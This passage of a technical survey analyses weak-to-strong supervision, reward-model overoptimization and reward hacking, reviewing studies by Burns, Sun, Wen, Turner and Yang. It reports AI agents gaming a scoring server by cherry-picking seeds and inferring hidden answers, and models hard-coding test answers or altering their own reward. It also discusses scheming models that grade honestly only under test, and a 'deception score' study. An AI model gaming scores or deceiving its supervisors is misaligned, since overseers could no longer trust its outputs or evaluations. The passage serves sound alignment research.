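Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, carried out an early version of the plan from start to finish. They used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. The models had solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The researchers trained graders on the easy problems and used them to score solutions to the hard ones. The main type of grader was a *process reward model*, which judges each step of a solution. The policies and graders started from Llemma, a language model for mathematics, in its 7 and 34 billion parameter versions.

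Sun and colleagues first used the graders to choose among finished solutions. In *weighted voting*, the policy writes many solutions to a problem, and the answer whose solutions have the highest total score wins. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions from a model of the same size, also trained on easy problems, had reached 46.0%. Weighted voting helped most on the harder problems, and the 7-billion grader improved the results of the 34-billion policy. Weighted voting also beat best-of-n, which they suspected of overoptimizing the reward. One overrated solution can mislead best-of-n, but in a weighted vote it must outweigh all the solutions that reach a different answer.

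They got a similar result with programming. A 34-billion-parameter grader trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs for each interview-level problem, and the share solved completely rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of these problems, so the grader often failed to choose a correct program when there was one.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives its accuracy on the test problems for two sources of training data.

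| Training | PRM800K data, levels 1–3 | PRM800K data, levels 4–5 | MetaMath data, levels 1–3 | MetaMath data, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Easy problems, real answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| All problems, real answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| All problems, real answers for easy ones only, plus the step grader | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

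The policy trained with the grader did best in every column. It beat even the policy that had the real answers to the hard problems, probably because a struggling policy learns more from a score for each step than from a single verdict on its final answer. But the gains on hard problems are very small. The test contains 262 of them, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is seven more problems solved, and the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three. Compared with training on easy problems alone, training with the grader led to two more hard problems solved in each case, which could easily be chance. The voting results are better evidence that the graders could judge hard problems.

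The experiment also differs from the plan in ways that favour a good result. The labels on the easy problems were reliable, so the grader had to extend correct judgments to harder cases rather than overcome wrong ones. Training lasted only 500 steps with a KL penalty. Sun and colleagues also chose which version of each policy to keep by its accuracy on 500 further problems from all five levels, so they used correct answers to hard problems to decide when to stop. This would have hidden any fall in true quality later in a run.

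### Later attempts

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since come to rely mostly on answers that a program can check. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that step graders are kept in a supporting role because they have blind spots, and trusting them naively can let a noisy score override a reliable check. Its step grader takes over when the checker marks every sampled answer wrong and so gives the policy nothing to learn from. This makes sense for mathematics, but it doesn't help with the tasks the plan is for, where no program can check the answer.

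The experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues comes closer. They used a variant of their algorithm to label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on the labels. They then trained one assistant against this reward model and another against a reward model built from production-quality human labels, each for 250,000 episodes. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of pipeline for moral judgments and also includes a human-supervised policy for comparison.

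The Sonnet result shows that a reward model built without human labels can train a useful assistant under ordinary conditions. It gives less evidence about weak supervision, since the labels came from the strong model itself. A stronger reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, judged the two assistants, so the comparison could miss any error that judge shares with the reward models used in training.

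It is still uncertain whether weak labels can produce a good reward model. Burns and colleagues found weak-to-strong generalization poorest on reward modeling, where students usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap (a PGR of about 0.1). In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to search for better training methods. On small models, the PGR for judging chat replies rose from 0.23, the best that two of the researchers had reached by hand, to 0.97. When the team applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, within noise. The team didn't train a policy against any of the resulting models.

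### The step that Burns and colleagues left out

Burns and colleagues, who hold this view, raise the strongest objection to it. They state that they "do not study the RL step" and treat the accuracy of the reward model as the goal. They leave to future work testing whether a student with a high PGR withstands optimization pressure, and they ask whether reinforcement learning could safely use such a reward model. In an appendix, they say their plan assumes that either the elicited concepts can be made robust enough against overoptimization or a small amount of optimization will be enough to solve the problem.

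Leike agreed that this was important and that the team had not studied it. He was uneasy about relying on generalization where nobody can check the result, which he called a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably know when its developers were taking that leap, and that would be a natural time to turn on them. He suggested using the weakly supervised reward model to evaluate a policy trained by other means. This avoids most of the optimization problem, as long as the developer doesn't keep retraining the policy until it passes.

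### Testing a grader before using it

Defenders of the plan can reply that a developer chooses the grader before training begins and can test it first. The density ratio from the last section shows what such a test can guarantee, because the grader's error rate can't grow by a larger factor than the ratio's maximum. With a KL penalty and scores between 0 and 1, the formula for the trained policy gives

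$$\frac{\pi_L(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \;\le\; e^{L}.$$

Suppose the developer wants the grader's error rate to stay below 5%. At $L=2$ the ratio is at most 7.4, so the starting error rate must be below about 0.7%. A developer who checks about 440 of the starting policy's answers and finds no grading errors can be 95% confident of that. At $L=8.2$, where accuracy peaked in the earlier example, the ratio could be as high as 3,600, and the same guarantee would require more than 200,000 checked answers with no errors. These are worst-case figures, and a real policy may do far better. But such a guarantee covers only light training, so it suits the version of the assumption in which a little optimization is enough.

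The test also needs answers whose quality the developer already knows, but the plan is meant for tasks where people can't judge quality. Radhakrishnan suggests testing on a similar field that people can evaluate, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, which may be as hard as AI safety research but has had far more work put into it. Developers could run such tests on the models they plan to deploy. But a model could probably tell the checkable field from the real one, so a *scheming* model, one that hides its aims in order to pursue them later, could grade honestly in the test and dishonestly afterwards. In a harsher test, one team would sabotage copies of the model and another would have to show that the method still works with them. Radhakrishnan thinks this is probably too strict for weak-to-strong methods, but doesn't see how else to become confident that they would work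 on a scheming model.

### What the view predicts

An experiment could train the same policy against three frozen graders: the weak supervisor, the strong student, and a ceiling model of the student's size trained on correct labels. On this view, the policy trained against the student should reach higher true quality than the one trained against the supervisor, and should move further in KL divergence before its true quality starts to fall. The higher the student's PGR, the closer the policy trained against it should come, on both measures, to the one trained against the ceiling model.

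The view would be weakened if a student with a high PGR failed about as early as its supervisor, especially if the policy exploited the same kinds of wrong answer that the supervisor had overrated. It would also be weakened if two students with equal PGR failed at very different points, since PGR would then be measuring the wrong thing. If the ceiling model failed just as early as the student, the weak labels would not be the cause, and the doubtful assumption would be that a strong grader has few exploitable errors. A run that stops before any of the three policies declines can't distinguish these possibilities.

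## The view that optimizing against a grader is imitation by degrees

A third view, unlike the first two, treats copying labels and optimizing against a grader as one operation repeated a different number of times. In both procedures the strong model learns to imitate a set of labels or outputs, and the procedures differ in how much the weak model's scores have already shaped that set. If this is right, a developer who knows how often the starting policy writes each kind of answer, and how the weak model scores each kind, can work out beforehand how much optimization is safe.

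### From fixed labels to reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, describe reinforcement learning as a loop that finds data earning a high reward, then trains the policy to copy it. Copying fixed labels is the second step done once. Several common procedures fall between that single step and the full loop.

| Procedure | Where the judged outputs come from | How often the judgments change the next outputs |
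|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | The developer picks them before training | Never |
| Fixed preference pairs | Usually an earlier model, before training | Never |
| Best-of-n | The starting policy, n per prompt | Never; the scores only decide which output to keep |
| Fine-tuning on the best-scored outputs | The starting policy | Once |
| Repeated fine-tuning | The policy from the previous round | Once a round |
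| Online reinforcement learning | The current policy | At every training step |

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is the best-known way to train on fixed preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. The data are fixed, as in a copying experiment, and no grader scores new answers. Yet *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that the derivation of DPO implies the same optimal policy as fitting a reward model to the pairs and then training against it with a KL penalty.

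Best-of-n becomes a training method when the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers as if a person had written them. Meta used this method for the early versions of its Llama 2 chat models and later added PPO. *Llama 2* (2023) contrasts the two as breadth and depth, because fine-tuning draws many answers per prompt, all from the initial policy, while PPO draws one answer from a policy that the previous step has changed. Meta drew the answers only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones to copy the winners, so the smaller models were optimized against a reward model through ordinary imitation.

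With a pass-or-fail grader, even the training step is nearly the same as in imitation. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, multiplies each answer's update by its reward, so a failed answer contributes nothing and a passed one is treated exactly like an example to imitate. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore describes filtered imitation as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that training only on the answers that passed was competitive with PPO and another leading algorithm on reasoning tasks.

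### Repeated copying is enough for a collapse

In the earlier three-type example, the starting policy writes 30% correct answers, 69% plainly wrong ones and 1% polished wrong ones, and the grader passes 90%, 10% and 95% of them, respectively. Suppose in each round the grader gives one verdict on every answer, the developer discards the failures, and the policy learns to reproduce the mix that remains. Each round then multiplies each type's share by its pass rate and rescales the shares to sum to 100%. The resulting mix is the exact solution to Eysenbach and colleagues' objective for choosing data, which trades expected log reward against KL divergence from the current policy.

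One round raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 77.5%, and four rounds raise it to 96%. But the ratio of polished wrong answers to correct ones grows by about 5.6% every round. After 63 rounds the two are equally common, and after 100 rounds only 12% of the answers are correct. Each round in this calculation only imitates a fixed dataset. Eysenbach and colleagues praise supervised learning for its stability, but note in a footnote that repeating it may be less stable than training on one fixed dataset.

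### Best-of-n as a measured dose

Best-of-n is useful here because its KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n=16$ this gives 1.84 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* relied on the formula for values of $n$ up to 60,000, which is about 10 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. It is accurate when the starting policy almost never writes the same answer twice, but it can be far too high when there are few possible answers. For a policy that outputs one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes.

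The three-type example has few outcomes too, so the table gives both figures, treating the pass rates as noiseless scores. Best-of-n then returns a polished wrong answer whenever the $n$ draws include one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$. It returns a plainly wrong answer only if all the draws are plainly wrong, which happens with probability $0.69^n$.

| n | Correct | Plainly wrong | Polished but wrong | KL by the formula | Actual KL |
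|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 73.4% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 88.0% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 84.9% | 0.3% | 14.9% | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 3.62 | 2.70 |

Accuracy peaks at $n=10$. At $n=69$, with no change to the model's weights, the answers are half correct and half polished, the same mix that KL-penalized reinforcement learning reached at $L=68$. (It is a coincidence that 69 and 68 are so close.)

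The two methods get there by different routes, though. KL-penalized training peaks at 94.9% correct, while best-of-n never exceeds 88%. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it treats the 0.05 lead of a polished answer over a correct one the same as the 0.80 lead of a correct answer over a plainly wrong one. Noise in the scores also changes the result. If the grader gave a single pass-or-fail verdict on each draw, best-of-n would choose at random among the passes, and as $n$ grew it would level off at 77.5% correct, the result of one round of filtering.

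So the procedures push in the same direction, but there is no common unit for how far each has gone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same when they compared best-of-n with PPO. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step starts where the last one ended, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO therefore used far more KL for the same gain. When they plotted true quality against the grader's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO began with a wider gap between score and quality and peaked at a higher quality.

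### Reinforcement learning as an update to the starting model

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the formal argument for this view. It starts from the reweighting formula that produced the earlier table, which multiplies each answer's starting share by the exponential of $L$ times its score. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior (the beliefs held before any evidence), the exponential factor is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior (the beliefs after the update).

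In the three-type example, the prior odds are 30 to 1 in favour of a correct answer over a polished wrong one. The earlier collapse reached its halfway point at $L=68$ because that is the value at which the grader's evidence cancels those odds ($\ln 30 / 0.05 = 68$). A weak grader's small preference for polished errors is weak evidence, and it outweighs the prior only if training counts it many times.

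Korbak and colleagues also showed that maximizing reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the policy and this posterior. Ordinary supervised training also minimizes a divergence, from the distribution of the training data, so both kinds of training match a model to a fixed target. Supervised training penalizes a model for leaving out anything in the target, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning penalizes it for writing things the target rarely contains. To support their reading, Korbak and colleagues point to a method that also matches a target distribution and gets comparable results, but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

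The result depends on the KL penalty, because without it there is no posterior to match and the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not help. Developers also often limit training by stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result covers that case, though it treats such limiting results as only suggestive of real training anyway. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as early stopping in their runs, which suggests that the view may still hold approximately. Korbak and colleagues say that their account does not yet explain why the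 reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Reward strengthens what the policy already does

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner reached a related conclusion from how training works. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued against picturing a trained policy as something that wants reward. In policy gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button exists, its training will not have reinforced pressing it.

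A policy trained against a weak grader can therefore exploit the grader's weak points without searching for them, as in the theorem example. Turner maintains this position in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, which separates two things that people call "reward hacking". One is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. The other is choosing actions for the sake of the reward signal itself. Turner holds that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is of the first kind.

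Experiments on reasoning models give some support to the idea that reinforcement learning mostly reweights outputs a model could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. With one attempt, the trained models were well ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them, and on one benchmark a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. The base models could also plausibly have produced the trained models' reasoning. Because the rewards were based on correct answers, these results bear on where new behaviour comes from, not on what a policy does with a grader's mistakes.

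### Overoptimization without a live grader

If copying and optimizing lie on one scale, training on fixed data should produce some overoptimization too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models of three sizes on labelled pairs of summaries, using DPO and two similar methods, each with seven settings of the KL constraint. As the constraint loosened, the models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Loosely constrained models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these runs.

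Nothing in these runs scored a new summary, so the policies had no live grader to exploit. But similar curves can have different causes. DPO constrains only the relative probability of the two answers in each pair, so training can move probability to answers that appear in no pair. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to this. In the three-type example, by contrast, the damage comes from answers that the grader scored too highly. The experiment shows that training on fixed data doesn't protect a policy from overoptimization, which is a problem for the view that reinforcement learning marks the line between imitation and optimization. It is weaker evidence that the grader's errors behave the same way all along the scale.

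### Objections

The most serious objection is that long training produces behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. Suppose a wrong answer fools the grader only if it combines five habits, each of which appears independently in 1% of the starting policy's answers. The starting policy would combine all five in one of every ten billion answers, so no feasible best-of-n sampling would find the combination. But if each habit raises the score a little on its own, reinforcement learning can make the habits common one at a time until the combination appears.

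The reweighting formula still covers this case. With the same 0.05 lead over correct answers, the combination would draw level with them at $L=436$ instead of 68. Every step of training still reinforces only what the current policy has just written. The formula also implies that behaviour that never appears is never reinforced, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in practice. A common algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so a problem on which every sampled answer fails produces no update. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average. When the researchers first showed the model a few teacher-written solutions to problems near the edge of its ability, the share rose 9.8 points above the starting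 model, so the new behaviour came from copying someone else's work. However, Cai and colleagues cite other studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve.

The description therefore survives under this reply, but it is much less useful in practice. If the exploit is a combination that nobody could have sampled at the start, studying the starting policy won't reveal it, and the developer can't work out beforehand how much optimization pressure is safe.

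Another objection is that a capable model can represent its grader. Turner now concedes part of this. Language models have read a great deal about rewards and evaluation before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about the grader that training can reinforce. But Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make a model pursue reward for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model step by step to altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 sometimes do novel things that training never explicitly rewarded, so long as these fit the model's sense of what counts as solving the task.

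A defender of the scale can correctly say that reasoning about the grader is one more kind of output with a starting frequency, and that training reweights it like any other. But a phrase like "by a well-known theorem" is one exploit, whereas a habit of working out what the grader rewards produces a new exploit for each new problem or grader. The defender would then have to calculate with the starting frequencies of habits of thought, which are much harder to count than answers.

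Even a small KL budget can let a policy produce outputs that would otherwise be rare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that a tiny but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour a great deal. If scores are bounded, though, rare outputs add little to the average score. With scores between 0 and 1, making a rare answer appear once in a hundred times adds at most 0.01 to the average, and Pinsker's inequality implies that a budget of 0.02 nats can't move the share of any kind of answer by more than ten percentage points. Kwa and colleagues also searched automatically for text that a real reward model would overrate. A policy that gave their best find 1% of the time would have moved 13.35 nats from a chat model, for a gain in average score of only 0.026. This reassurance fails for the heavy-tailed scores discussed earlier, and it covers only average quality. A small budget doesn't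 protect a developer who can't tolerate hidden security holes in even 1% of programs.

The scale describes its starting point, plain imitation, least well. The calculations above take the grader's scores as given and amplify them. But a student that copies fixed labels can fail to learn the errors it can't predict, and so end up better than its supervisor. The reweighting formula doesn't explain that gain, so the view does little to explain why PGR is high in one experiment and low in another. The view does apply once someone uses the student's judgments to choose outputs.

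### Where pressure becomes harmful

On this view, harm begins when optimization has made the wrong answers that outscore correct ones about as common as the correct ones, not when training switches from copying to reinforcement learning. How much optimization that takes depends on how common those wrong answers are at the start and how much higher they score.

As a rough rule for best-of-n, $n$ should stay well below one divided by the starting share of polished wrong answers. If that share is 1%, accuracy peaks at $n=10$ and falls to half by $n=69$. If it is one in a million, best-of-10,000 still returns a correct answer 99% of the time. In KL-penalized training, accuracy falls to half when the optimization pressure equals the logarithm of the starting odds divided by the lead, so halving the lead doubles that pressure.

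Neither rule includes the grader's overall error rate. A fixed-label experiment could still help locate the boundary if it reported, for each kind of error, the score the weak model gave it and how often the strong model writes it.

A direct test would draw perhaps 100,000 answers from a starting policy, score them with a frozen grader and check them against the correct answers. The researchers could use this sample to predict accuracy at each grader score. They would then train three copies of the policy, one by repeated fine-tuning, one by KL-penalized reinforcement learning and one by reinforcement learning without a penalty, and compare their accuracy at equal grader scores. The view predicts that the three accuracies will be close to each other and to the prediction, and that the wrong answers will be of kinds already in the sample. It would count against the view if online training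 did much worse than repeated fine-tuning at the same score, or if the wrong answers were of kinds that the starting policy never wrote. The earlier test, in which the developer tells the policy about a new grader, would also refute the view for any policy whose wrong answers shifted at once.

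## What strong students do with a weak supervisor's fixed errors

Training a student on fixed labels involves no search for the supervisor's mistakes, so the result depends on how the student handles the mistakes already in its training data. It could average them out, copy them or make them worse. Experiments since 2023 have found all three, and which one occurs has depended more on whether the student can predict the mistakes than on how many the supervisor makes.

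### The founding experiment

Burns and colleagues drew supervisors and students from the GPT-4 family of pretrained models, which spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. For the language tasks, they converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to find the best first move of a puzzle, and the reward modeling task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

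Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
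| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

The last row matters most here because reward modeling is the only one of these tasks whose trained model would normally be used to grade a policy. The team raised PGR in reward modeling by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred. Passing labels up a chain of intermediate models helped a good deal in chess, slightly on the language datasets and not at all in reward modeling.

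The team worried that the students' pretraining data had included similar questions, so they ran an experiment with students that had learned from images without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The better student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42. Students can therefore outperform their supervisors even when their pretraining data doesn't include the task's answers, at least in this simple case.

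### Signs of copying

The students also copied the supervisor's errors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's real accuracy often rose at first and then fell. The fall came well before the student had seen every training example once, so it can't have been memorising particular examples and was probably learning what kinds of mistakes the supervisor made. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modeling and 0.15 on the language datasets, but finding that point requires correct labels. On the language datasets, using agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop captured only about a third of the gain.

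This decline looks a lot like overoptimization, but it has a floor that a policy trained against a grader lacks. On examples like those in training, a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would match the supervisor's accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Agreement was consistently high, and often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, the two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the supervisor is right when both are right or only the student is wrong. So if agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, both models are wrong more often than the student alone is wrong, which means the supervisor shares more than half of the student's errors.

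For example, suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 76% of the time, and they agree on 84% of questions. Out of every 100 questions, the student then copies 19 of the supervisor's 30 errors, corrects the other 11 and adds 5 of its own. The student could have a respectable PGR despite copying nearly two thirds of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them and the researchers didn't stop their training early. Perhaps it is easier for a large model to learn whether an answer is right than whether a much smaller model would label it right. This result may not hold when the supervisor is a person, because a future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. To test an extreme case, the team added the supervisor's verdict to every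 prompt, which made imitation trivial. PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

A student can also learn more than its answers show. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained model's activations and 78% on the same model's activations after it had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, and the probes were noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, but they needed correct labels to train.

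### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

The team's most successful remedy on the language datasets was a *confidence loss*. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

Most of the gain came from copying fewer mistakes. In a few of the best cases, the student's agreement with its supervisor fell below the student's own accuracy, which means it had corrected more than half of the supervisor's errors. Early stopping with an answer key now added only about 0.05, compared with 0.15 under plain training.

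The method relies on the student's opinion being better than the label. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and it hurt performance on some datasets. When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, the method raised average PGR only to 0.046, and results varied widely between tasks. A strong model with easy access to its supervisor's opinion can end up repeating it confidently.

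### Equal error rates, different errors

The clearest evidence on what happens to different kinds of error is in an appendix. Burns and colleagues trained a supervisor and a student, both linear classifiers, on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor and copied many of its errors.

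Then they replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random to match the earlier error rate. The student was now far more accurate than its labels. Finally, they combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

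Fully fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. The team built several sets of labels with identical error rates but different errors. In one set the errors were random. In the others they fell on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely across the sets. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training, while students whose labels were wrong on the longest prompts learned that pattern very quickly. Nothing in the labels marks a rule such as "reverse the answer when the prompt is long" as a mistake, and the rule is much easier to learn than the task.

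Systematic errors can also become slightly more frequent when a student copies them. In the earlier three-type example, the supervisor wrongly passed 95 of every 100 polished wrong answers, and a student that always chose the more likely verdict passed all 100.

### Better methods and their limits

By 2026 plain training on weak labels was only a baseline. In work by Wen and colleagues on the chat-reply task, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to 0.97 in five days of parallel work, at a cost of about $18,000.

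Most of the agents' successful methods improved on plain copying by using the strong model's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. The method that scored 0.93 used no labels to find a direction in the strong model's activations that seemed to track the truth, then gave little weight to examples where the direction's prediction differed from the supervisor's label. Another scored 0.78 by estimating how reliable the supervisor was on each kind of example and combining its label with the strong model's prior prediction. A third scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model already organised the data.

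These methods also depend on the student's own predictions being good enough to use. The team applied two of them to the maths and code tasks, retuning only their settings. The better one worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

The same problem limited the method with the 0.78 PGR on Claude Sonnet 4, where the base model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects the prompt format was to blame, since the model had to choose with a single letter without reasoning first. That may be right, but the high PGR has so far been shown only on one pair of small models.

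A developer with some correct labels can also filter the supervisor's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on the supervisor's internal states to predict which of its labels are right, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be right. Each student can become the next supervisor in a chain. The strong model doesn't need to have its own opinion, but someone has to check a sample of the answers, and the filter can only learn to spot the kinds of error in that sample.

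### Agents with a score to chase

In Wen's study, the students learned from fixed labels and had no score to optimize, but the agents that designed the students' training could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the PGR.

The agents gamed the score in several ways. Some trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Some inferred hidden answers from small changes in the score. On the maths task they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on the code task they ran the programs instead of judging them, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

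The server calculated the score from correct answers, so the agents had no weak grader to fool. Repeated feedback on one finite test was enough. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the agents were far more capable than the four-billion-parameter students and could run code and plan. Still, even more capable students couldn't have done any of this, because their training labels stayed the same whatever they did.

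Keeping the luckiest seed is also an example of regressional Goodhart. If the agents try many versions and keep the one with the highest measured PGR, part of its lead is luck, so its true PGR is probably lower. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets.

### Failing where the supervisor is unsure

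The evidence so far suggests that, at worst, a student trained to copy its supervisor reproduces the supervisor's errors. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* by asking whether a strong student might behave well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and badly where the supervisor is ignorant.

The weak supervisors learned from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of replies to prefer the harmless one. They then labelled another 4,000 pairs for the students, and the researchers kept 4,000 more for testing. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with later checks on Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers counted a model as "knowing" a test case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75.

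Next they gave some students a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In the *implicit* version, they added 4,000 correctly labelled pairs about helpfulness. In the *explicit* version, an extra training term pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. They compared these students with students trained on harmlessness alone to find the test cases they got wrong only because of the second goal. The *deception score* is the share of these cases where the strong model would know the right answer and the weak model would not.

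In the reward-modeling experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher and rose as the gap between the models widened, with some passing 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. When the supervisor was the largest GPT-2, the score grew faster than the share of all test cases that fell in this region, which the researchers take as a sign that stronger students are more prone to deceive. They found the same pattern with DPO and a related method, SimPO, which train students on which reply the supervisor preferred but not on its confidence. With SimPO, students of the two weakest supervisors also ended up less accurate than those supervisors.

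The explicit version's extra term reacts to the student's own predictions during training, as a reward would, so this version isn't a pure fixed-label experiment. The implicit version is a fair test of fixed labels, and its students failed in the same region. Each experiment had only one run.

This may not deserve the word "deception." Yang and colleagues suggest that the student recognizes what its supervisor doesn't know and sacrifices accuracy there. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the student to know anything about its supervisor, is that the supervisor's labels are close to random where it is unsure and teach the student little about harmlessness. The student's preference is weak in those cases, so a competing goal overturns it there first.

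The paper's worked example, in which a user asks about ways to steal electricity, fits this reading. The small model trained on correct labels gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.43, and the large one gave it 0.99. The student trained on the small model's labels gave it 0.53, just above 0.5, and adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 0.30.

The simpler explanation also fits one of their negative results. Training students only on correct, confident labels didn't improve the deception score. This surprised them, but removing the doubtful labels leaves the student with no training on cases the supervisor finds hard. A better test would make the labels noisy on cases the supervisor knows well. If the failures moved to those cases, the cause would be the poor labels, not anything the student had noticed about its supervisor.

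One result is similarly ambiguous. Students with no second goal also failed disproportionately in the region that only the strong model knows. More of the labels there are wrong, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of those errors from deception.

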